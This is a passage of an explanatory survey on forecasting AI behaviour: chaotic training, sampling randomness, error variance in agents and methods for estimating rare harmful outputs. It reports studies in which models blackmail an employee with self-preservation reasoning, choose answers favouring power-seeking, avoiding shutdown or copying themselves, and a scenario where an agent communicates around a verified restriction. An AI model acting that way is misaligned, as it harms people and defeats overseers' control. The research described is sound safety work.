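Proving the same thing for a large network is not feasible, so Ly and Gong looked for signs of riddling. They trained about 500,000 networks of various designs to classify images or text. Their main example was an image network called VGG-12, which learned to recognise handwritten digits from a training set with half of its examples deliberately mislabelled. They classified its final states by which neurons in its last hidden layer had faded to zero. A grid of about 65,000 nearby starting points led to 1,772 different final states. The exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude in distance. Changing the last bit of a starting weight, the smallest change the computer can represent, altered the final state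 47.7% of the time.

Two networks with different weights can still give the same answers, so Ly and Gong compared the trained networks' predictions. Pairs that had started almost identically disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, or 290 images in 10,000. Their behaviour was therefore much more predictable than their weights, but bringing their starting points closer together did not reduce the disagreement (the corresponding exponent was 0.00 ± 0.01). Thirty-one other measures of how similarly two networks behave gave consistent results.

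The limit depends on how people train the network. At lower learning rates, both the final state and the predictions became reproducible, though in most of the configurations tested this also made training less successful. An engineer can also repeat a run exactly by saving every bit of the starting weights and using deterministic arithmetic, but cannot use one run to predict the outcome of another that started very slightly differently.

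All of this concerns which network training will produce, not what a finished network will answer. Someone who has the trained weights does not need to predict the result of training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* warns that a tiny change to one weight can alter a whole network's behaviour, but this warning rests on an experiment that changed a weight before training began, so it applies to training rather than to a finished network. Riddling still matters to a developer who plans to retrain a model and hopes that the new version will behave exactly like the old one.

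### Finished models that take unpredictable routes

A related effect occurs in some finished models. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied looped reasoning models, which pass an internal state through the same layers repeatedly until their answer stops changing. The models were small, specialised networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual riddles. One was a language model with 140 million weights. The experiments did not include chatbots that reason by writing out text, which work differently.

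The internal state usually starts from arbitrary numbers. Lai and colleagues varied only these numbers, keeping the model and the puzzle fixed, and counted how many loops the model needed before its answer settled. They switched off any random noise the model would normally add along the way. On easy puzzles, nearby starting points took similar times. On hard ones, a tiny change to the starting numbers could make the model take far longer, and the map of solving times was fractal, with new detail appearing as the researchers magnified it.

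They call this transient chaos, because it ends when the model reaches a stable answer. Before then, the internal state can pass close to a saddle point, which attracts it along some directions and repels it along others. A ball rolling towards a mountain pass similarly slows down near the top, and a slight difference in its path decides which side it rolls down. When Lai and colleagues decoded the internal state near these points, they found answers that were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with repeated digits or maze routes that ended in a dead end.

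They also followed a small network as it learned to solve sets of equations with 6,561 candidate answers. Early in training, it settled smoothly on a nearby answer, which was usually wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, it began to solve the problems, and the wrong answers changed from stable end points into saddle points. The network could now escape from them, but it also began to take unpredictable detours on the way.

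The runs in these experiments varied mainly in how long the model took, rather than in the answer it gave. This is partly because Lai and colleagues excluded any set of starting points from which fewer than 90% of runs reached the final solution. For the remaining sets, an observer could confidently predict the answer but would have little idea how long the model would take to reach it. This uncertainty matters more to a company that pays for computing time than to one that only needs the maze solved.

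Lai and colleagues found that for some of these models the pattern became simpler at very fine scales, which makes forecasts easier once the starting point is known accurately enough. The models were also deterministic in these tests, so anyone with the starting numbers could run a copy and count the loops.

### Predicting a more intelligent agent

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for a limit that has nothing to do with noise or chaos. In Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, the claim is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

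1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

Cheating at chess shows the problem with the third step. A person who copies the moves of a strong program on a phone makes the same decisions as a far better player. If this does not make the person as good as the program, then making the same decisions does not require the same ability, and the third step fails. If the person and the phone together count as the player, the fourth step fails, because the definition compares the superintelligence with a person alone. Similarly, an observer who has the network, its inputs and its random draws can run a copy and learn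 its next action without understanding the reasons for it.

The proof supports a narrower conclusion. If being smarter means reaching decisions that no unaided person could work out, then no unaided person can work out all of a smarter system's decisions. The proof doesn't show how many of those decisions are unpredictable, or which ones. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when the rules allow only one. Someone who has watched a player open a hundred games the same way can predict the next opening without being able to explain it.

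Yampolskiy's examples fit this narrower conclusion. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and of AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, did not know which move their program would play on each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win. Both programs did win, and the developers could reliably foresee that outcome because the programs were skilled.

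Yampolskiy accepts that observers can predict outcomes and make statistical forecasts, and quotes several people who think much is predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligent agents to follow some rules of economic rationality, and thinks people could infer a lot from the agents' values about the world they would create. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities. Contributors to Arbital, a website about AI safety and mathematics, write that the more intelligent a program is, the less sure people are of its exact actions and the more sure they are of the result.

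A forecast of the result helps only if the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. Even then, it may omit the most important part, which is how the system will reach that result. Yampolskiy notes that a system can reach a desirable state in countless ways, most of which have harmful side effects. This problem is easy to miss in chess, where every legal route to checkmate is acceptable. But a forecast that an agent will succeed in raising a company's profits is a poor one, because it does not rule out fraud.

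Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This does not follow from the proof. Safety requires certain properties to hold, such as an agent never transferring money without approval, and a property can hold for every possible action even if nobody knows which action comes next. Nobody can say which move a strong chess program will play next, but if its software accepts only legal moves, that move will be legal. In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy grants that people can verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program from its source code and control it completely.

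That program is an easy case because people know everything that can happen in the game. Yampolskiy describes a much harder case, in which a system has information about the world that people lack and can win in ways they would not recognise in advance. An engineer might then prove that an agent cannot send messages over the network but overlook another way for it to communicate. Such gaps in people's knowledge of a system's surroundings are a serious reason to doubt particular guarantees, but they do not show that the idea of predicting something more intelligent is contradictory.

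### Programs without shortcuts

A different obstacle is that running a program may be the fastest way to find out what it does. Yampolskiy cites the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls this computational irreducibility. Some calculations have shortcuts. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one by one takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total almost at once. Wolfram claims that many programs with complex behaviour have no such formula.

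The standard examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns so irregular that the only known way to find the thousandth row is to compute the 999 before it.

These automata have no noise, so anyone who starts one from the same row gets the same pattern. A repeatable program can therefore keep surprising the person who wrote it. This is another problem for the idea that new behaviour needs unrepeatable runs, especially since Karelin and colleagues cite work suggesting that open-ended novelty may require irreducibility.

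Language models seem to have something like this property for exact wording, since even a deterministic server has to run the network to find the words. However, Yampolskiy does not show that any particular network is irreducible. If one were, its output could still be known, but finding it would take as much work as producing it. A company can check a model's answer before sending it to the customer, but this is harder with an agent that acts in the world. No number of test runs can settle what a program will do on infinitely many inputs, and for some questions of that kind no general method can exist.

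A system's large-scale behaviour may be predictable even when the only way to learn its details is to run it. Yampolskiy reports that the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata that seemed irreducible at lower resolution, with each new cell summarising a block of old ones. For some of these automata, the physicists found a simpler automaton that reproduced the large-scale pattern without tracking the small-scale details, and some of the simpler automata were predictable.

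The equivalent for a language model would be a rule that predicts whether it will refuse a request without predicting the wording of the refusal. The results on cellular automata show that such a rule can exist even when the details can only be found by running the system step by step. But one may not exist for every property people care about, so researchers have to look for a rule for each property separately.

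## How much of the outcome random sampling decides

The four views treat the random draw differently, but how much this matters in practice depends on what the draw changes. People can ignore the draw when they forecast what a model will do if it changes only the wording of an answer. The close choice in the answers about Feynman, for example, hardly affected the meaning. But other close choices change the result. If the draw determines whether an agent grants a refund, anyone without a record of the draws can only give odds for a single run.

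### Most tokens are nearly certain

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is the sum of −p ln p over those tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is zero if one token is certain, and 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote at a temperature of 1 while solving competition mathematics problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, which in a choice between two tokens would mean that one had a probability of about 99.9%. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, equivalent to a split of about 60 to 40 between two tokens. The model was typically least certain about words that link or begin steps in an argument, such as "however", "wait" and "suppose", and most certain about word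 endings and fragments of code or formulas.

Wang and colleagues call the uncertain (high-entropy) tokens forks, because they can send the reasoning in different directions. Lowering the temperature for these tokens alone reduced the model's accuracy much more than lowering it for all the others. But a high-entropy choice is not always important. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning. Many of the rest affected only the phrasing or the details of a calculation.

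Training a raw model to be an assistant removes many of the choices left to random sampling. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. Assistant training divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Even a branching factor of 1.2 leaves as much uncertainty over 100 tokens as a choice between about 83 million equally likely texts. The branching factor does not measure how many of those texts would lead to the same result.

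### Resampling from the middle of an answer

Researchers can find which choices matter by stopping an answer partway, letting the model finish it many times, and counting how often each final answer appears. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They began with an answer generated by greedy decoding. At each position, they listed the tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. Analysing one answer this way took about a million tokens.

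The researchers then looked for points where the odds of the final answers suddenly shifted. The share of answers with at least one such point was zero for simple puzzles about coin flips, 27% for school mathematics, 43% for a broad test of knowledge, and 63% for a task that involved joining the last letters of four names.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia", after which almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. If it had written "Robin" instead, the odds would have been very different. Sometimes the deciding token was less obvious. In one mathematics problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

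Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If half of all possible continuations would end in a certain answer, the share in a sample of 30 typically differs from half by about 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 200 continuations per candidate token on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two of them. Most of the fluctuations shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise should. The odds then hardly changed over long stretches of text, with a few sharp jumps between them. This is good evidence that most draws have little effect on the answer and a few have a large one, although it comes from two models with 8 billion weights and fairly short texts.

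The choice of a whole sentence can also change the final answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 solutions, each about 144 sentences long, by a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion weights. For each sentence, the researchers compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from continuations that replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than those that carried out a calculation.

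One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. The model's reasoning initially led towards 20, and the share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from the 6th sentence to the 12th. In the 13th, the model started converting the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so their results show where random sampling matters when an answer is in doubt, but not how often answers are in doubt.

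A different draw may also have no lasting effect, because the model can return to the same idea later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an employee. From each of four models, they took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. If an idea reappeared after they replaced its sentence, they kept resampling until it no longer did. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

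Macar and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant, running each prompt 100 times. They again selected prompts because the answers varied, and across the eight they chose, the model answered "yes" in 46.3% of runs on average. For those prompts, random sampling largely determined whether the model recommended an interview.

Yang and colleagues report that a reasoning model's accuracy dropped sharply when they resampled its answers from the 25th or the 200th token onward. A new continuation drawn from the same probabilities should be as good on average as the original, so the drop probably comes from some other difference between the original and resampled answers.

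### Answers that hardly vary

A model that samples its tokens can still give the same answer almost every time. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number between 1 and 5, 10 or 100. The test used seven languages and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2, with 100 requests for each combination, or 75,600 in all. The models often repeated the same numbers, which differed between models and languages. Someone who knew which numbers a model tended to repeat could often guess its answer without knowing the seed.

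One of the six, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning first. Its approach varied greatly from one request to the next, and included imaginary dice rolls, the digits of pi, and counting the letters in a word. It still tended to arrive at similar numbers, so random sampling changed the reasoning much more than the answer.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes another case at a temperature of 1. Cui and Yu told each model how many of 10 coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They then simulated 10 new flips of a coin that lands heads at the predicted rate, gave the model the result, and repeated the process. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fitted a fixed rule of multiplying the number of heads by ten. Under this rule, the process always ends with a coin that lands only heads or only tails, and the starting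 number determines the odds of each.

Several other models reached the same spread of predictions wherever they started, and all the models did so on a similar task about life expectancy. Cui and Yu interpret this as a sign that the models were choosing at random. But the simulated flips are random too, so a model that moved its prediction towards 50 by a fixed rule could produce the same pattern. Asking each model the same question many times would test this more directly.

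The temperature setting also matters less for some models than for others. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling, and at a temperature of 1 without it. The accuracy of a raw Llama model with 70 billion weights fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the assistant version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The accuracy of an assistant with 8 billion weights fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, although Yang and colleagues describe assistants as largely insensitive to these settings.

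### Consistent and varying errors

Suppose two models each average 80% on a test of 100 questions. Model A always fails the same 20 questions, while Model B has an independent 20% chance of failing each question every time it takes the test. If the test is repeated, Model A's results stay the same, but Model B's score and the questions it fails will vary.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors in one run | 20 | 20 |
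| Average errors after a majority vote of five runs | 20 | about 6 |
| Questions answered correctly in all five runs | 80 | about 33 |
| Standard deviation of the score between runs | 0 points | 4 points |

A majority vote fails on a question only if at least three of the five answers are wrong, which has a probability of 5.8% for Model B. Voting cannot help Model A, because its five answers to a question are all the same. Voting can also increase the failure rate. If a model fails a question 60% of the time, a majority vote of five fails 68% of the time.

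Model B is better for a user who can ask several times and compare the answers, while Model A is better for a user who needs the model to succeed at the same task every time. Model A is also easier to predict, because one run shows every question it will fail. For Model B, even a complete record of past runs gives only the probability that it will fail a given question on the next run.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors in this way to see whether more capable models fail consistently or erratically. They use a standard formula from statistics:

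error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, a model that fails a question with probability q has an error of q on that question, which is the sum of its bias², q², and its variance, q(1 − q). Model B's error of 0.2 is the sum of a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so variance makes up 80% of its error, compared with none of Model A's.

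One study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so this could mean that models fail less consistently on hard questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question or programming task. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar. Difficulty is therefore not the only explanation, but the comparison does not show that long reasoning causes erratic errors, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may also write more. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning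 budget, variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest ones, its share stayed the same or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy. The share can rise without the model becoming more erratic. If bias² falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while variance stays at 0.1, variance's share rises from 25% to 50% even though the total error halves.

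Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with clear targets, where they believe the training goals were close to the intended ones. They accept that bias could dominate if developers trained a model towards the wrong goal. Some of the variance in the multiple-choice tests also came from changing the worked examples in the prompt between samples, rather than from random draws.

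### Why agents vary more

In an agent, a sampled token can become an action that changes what the model reads next. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that may check the account in one run, ask the customer a question in another, and pass the case to a person in a third. Two runs can also differ with the same random draws, because the agent may retrieve different notes from its memory, a tool may time out, or someone may have updated the order database. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database from changing, so to replay a run, engineers also have to save everything the agent read, including retrieved documents and tool responses.

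These sources of variation can reinforce each other. In a simple test by Yang and colleagues, the model had a larger number of plausible next tokens after a message that upset part of an agent's plan than after a message that everything was going as expected. A surprise from the environment can therefore make the random choice of the next token matter more.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the combined effect in 60,000 runs of coding agents, using three models and two sets of surrounding software. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, so sampling cannot be the only cause. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies.

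Scores for newer models can be quite stable. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents build and modify web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for some models. The standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for two other Claude models, while different tiers of models scored at least 0.05 apart. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a total score can be stable even when the individual results behind it vary. With 10,000 questions instead of 100, for example, Model B's score would vary by only 0.4 points, but each answer would be as uncertain as before.

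Repeated runs can also differ in more than whether they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures separately whether an agent gets the same result, takes the same actions and uses the same resources each time. An agent that always completes a refund but takes different steps each time is predictable for the customer, but much less so for an auditor who has to check those steps.

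### The case against a single repeatable answer

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) responds directly to the Thinking Machines article and argues that making outputs repeatable is the wrong aim. It describes a language model as a set of probabilities over possible texts, and argues that reducing it to one fixed answer per prompt hides how it behaves.

The researchers claim that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, causes four kinds of harm. Testing a single answer misses successes and failures that appear with repeated sampling and reworded prompts. Greedy decoding can also hide abilities that emerge gradually or suddenly as models grow. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning stop working well if every line is the same. Safety tests miss rare but dangerous answers, and anyone who finds a prompt that produces one can reproduce it reliably.

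These are good objections to greedy decoding and to testing each prompt once, but not to repeatability, since sampled answers can be repeatable too. A researcher can run a prompt with seeds 1 to 1,000 on a batch-invariant server, get the same variety of answers as with unrecorded seeds, and then replay any of them. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning can use a different seed for each. A company can also choose a new secret seed for every request and store it, so its engineers can reproduce a dangerous answer but an attacker cannot count on getting it again.

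Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from rounding effects. They also distinguish between getting identical text, the same probabilities, and the same meaning. They would prioritise the last two, which is reasonable for most users. But stable probabilities are easier to check on a repeatable server, because any difference between two runs with the same seed then points to a change in the system.

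### Separating the draw from everything else

Studies so far have mostly used small or older models, and several used questions selected because their answers varied. To measure how much of the outcome random sampling determines in ordinary use, researchers would need to run current models many times on each of a representative set of tasks. They would change only the seed, keep the prompt, memory, tools and environment fixed, and use a server that gives the same output when the seed and inputs are the same.

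If pᵢ is the success rate on task i and p̄ is the average over all tasks, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across tasks

The left side is the total variation in outcomes. The first term on the right is the part due to the draw, and the second is the part due to differences between tasks. The total is 0.16 for both Model A and Model B, but in Model A it all comes from differences between tasks, while in Model B it all comes from the draw. Real models probably lie between the two.

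Researchers could then keep the seeds fixed and vary the wording of the request, the contents of memory or the state of the environment, one at a time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that operate a computer, examining ambiguous instructions and changes of plan separately, but it groups random draws with changes in the environment. These two need separate tests, because fixing the seeds controls only the draws.

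If random sampling decided only a small share of the outcome, forecasters could mostly ignore it and study which tasks a model fails. The dispute over recorded draws would then matter mainly for reproducing exact wording and for the few decisions that are close. If sampling decided a large share of decisions such as refunds or job interviews, even someone who knew the model's probabilities perfectly could not be sure of the result for one customer or applicant until the model had made its draws.

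## Whether future behaviour can be forecast from observed behaviour

Most people who rely on a language model need to know how likely its next answer is to be correct, safe or useful, not its exact wording. Past behaviour is often the only evidence they have. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a field of research devoted to forecasting measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, which it calls validity indicators.

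The paper argues against trying to predict everything a system does, because people use generative models partly to get text they could not have predicted, and nobody can check a general-purpose system on every possible input. But an average score is too crude, because it does not show which tasks will fail. In the paper's example, six self-driving systems all have an average performance of 62.5%. Performance depends on how winding the road is for the first system, on fog for the second, and on a simple combination of the two for the next two systems. The last two follow no obvious pattern. A passenger could use a map to decide whether to trust the first system, but would have little more than the average for judging the last two.

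The paper therefore recommends training a separate predictor on past results to estimate the chance of success on each new task, so that people can turn down the risky ones. It also argues that predictability should take priority over performance. That makes sense when people can turn a task down, but less so when they can't, such as when someone is already on a foggy mountain in a car that predictably fails in fog.

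Consistent behaviour is not enough for this kind of forecast. In the earlier comparison with Model B, Model A failed the same questions every time, but nobody could predict its results on new questions unless those failures had something in common.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and smaller when p is higher. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, though a rate of 0.1% would still mean a million failures in a billion uses. In general, after n runs without a failure, the tester can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

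| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure. Running one prompt 3,000 times gives a limit for that prompt only. If the server is repeatable and uses greedy decoding, every run gives the same output, so the 3,000 runs count as one observation. If the tester's software misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

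The same cautions apply when failures are common. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each. Of the 1,200 answers, 53% contained harmful content. The testers chose prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, so this figure is not the rate of harmful content in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. It also does not give the rate for a later model.

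The margin of error also depends on what the figure is supposed to describe. For 1,200 independent answers, it would be about 3 percentage points either way. But if each prompt always produced the same verdict, the test would contain only 60 independent observations, and the margin for other prompts of the same kind would be about 13 points. Repeating the same prompts more often would not reduce that margin.

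### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to make tests resemble real use. The developer takes conversations with earlier models, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off before a reply. The new model writes that reply, and the developer checks it for misbehaviour. The developer can then state the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate users encounter. Researchers without access to private logs can start with public collections of chats, although these may not represent a company's actual traffic.

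Agents are the hardest case, because the developer may have to reconstruct the files, web pages and databases that the agent would have used. The saved conversations also contain the old model's replies, so they cannot show what users would have written in response to the new one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that if a behaviour is rare enough, this kind of simulation cannot measure its rate.

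### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model may pass a test even though some of the prompts had a small chance of making it fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measure the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. For example, a model might refuse two dangerous requests every time a tester tries them, even though it would answer the first once in a thousand attempts and the second once in a billion. The first request is much more informative about what could happen when millions of people use the model.

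The method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate these from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and then use the formula for larger values of n.

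Suppose that Q(100) is 0.0001% and Q(1,000) is 0.01%. The left side of the formula then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, so it should fall by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
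| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

In this example, the riskiest prompt in the small test would almost never produce the behaviour, but the riskiest of a million prompts would produce it about once in 15 attempts.

Small risks also add up across many requests. If a million people each send a request with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was very risky.

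### How accurate the extrapolations were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

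Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of focusing on the riskiest ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any text. In a more realistic test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times, and the researchers counted the answers that contained a key term. Forecasts of whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its attempts were right 75% of the time.

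Another experiment used system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for a particular job. The researchers forecast whether any of tens of thousands of these would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 on the questions that matter most, where no system prompt in the small test had made the model favour the bad answer. This was only modestly better than the simpler method, which had an error of 18 points on those questions. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

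All these forecasts assume that the small test and later use draw on the same kinds of prompts. Attackers break this assumption when they learn from failed attempts and change their approach. The forecasts also rely on only ten prompts, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of requests, but they tested it only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. Forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion means extrapolating a thousand times further than they tested. The method would also miss a behaviour that only one secret phrase could trigger, since a test without the phrase might contain no near misses.

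### Other ways to measure rare behaviour

In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied a narrower problem. They estimated how often a model with greedy decoding would produce one particular rare token on prompts from an artificial source. They compared two approaches. Importance sampling favours prompts that make the token more likely, then corrects for that bias. If a tester picks some prompts 1,000 times more often than they would normally occur, each appearance of the token on those prompts counts as a thousandth of one. The other approach uses the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token, which show how close the rare token came to being chosen. It fits a curve to these scores and extends it to the point where the rare token would be chosen.

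Both approaches need access to the model's internal scores or weights. Eshra and colleagues developed a method that needs only the model's answers, and tested it on ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method searches for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. It starts with a random set of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, and varies them to get a new set that is at least as extreme. It repeats this until enough prompts produce results beyond a chosen limit.

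The program calculates the probability from the share it kept at each step. If it keeps the top 10% three times and 30% of the final set crosses the limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. As few as 200 answers can be enough, whereas 200 random prompts would probably contain no example of something that rare. But the program assembles its prompts from tokens with the help of another language model, and a different helper model gives different probabilities. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

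*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses natural questions instead. It starts with 309 questions, each in 25 wordings, and estimates the chance of a harmful answer for 30% of the 7,725 prompts. If a share F of these have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. If F is 99.9%, the chance for 1,000 new prompts is 63%. The forecasts matched the results on the other 70% of the prompts well. But if wordings of the same question appeared in both groups, this was easier than forecasting the risk of new questions.

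### When good behaviour in one setting leaves the next one open

The statistical methods all extrapolate to more prompts of the same kind. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent in a new kind of situation. They consider a case very favourable to the observer, in which the agent has an internal model of how the world works and always chooses the best action according to that model. In the familiar setting, the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct. The observer has unlimited data on what the agent did there and what happened, but cannot look inside the agent.

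Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can prove that there is at least one available action the agent will not take, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action except one. When there are only two actions, the definitions are equivalent.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to get as many good outcomes as possible. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, and only types 1 and 4 naturally have good blood pressure. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. The table shows the outcomes under two internal models the AI might have, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Each pair gives the outcome of treatment 0, then treatment 1.

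| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Before the new drug, both models | With the new drug, first model | With the new drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | poor | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | poor | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | good | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | poor | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share with a good outcome | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

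The two models make the same predictions about the original setting, so more data from that setting would not help tell them apart. An AI with either model would choose treatment 1 there and get the same results. With the new drug, an AI with the first model would still choose treatment 1, but an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen these patients with good blood pressure.

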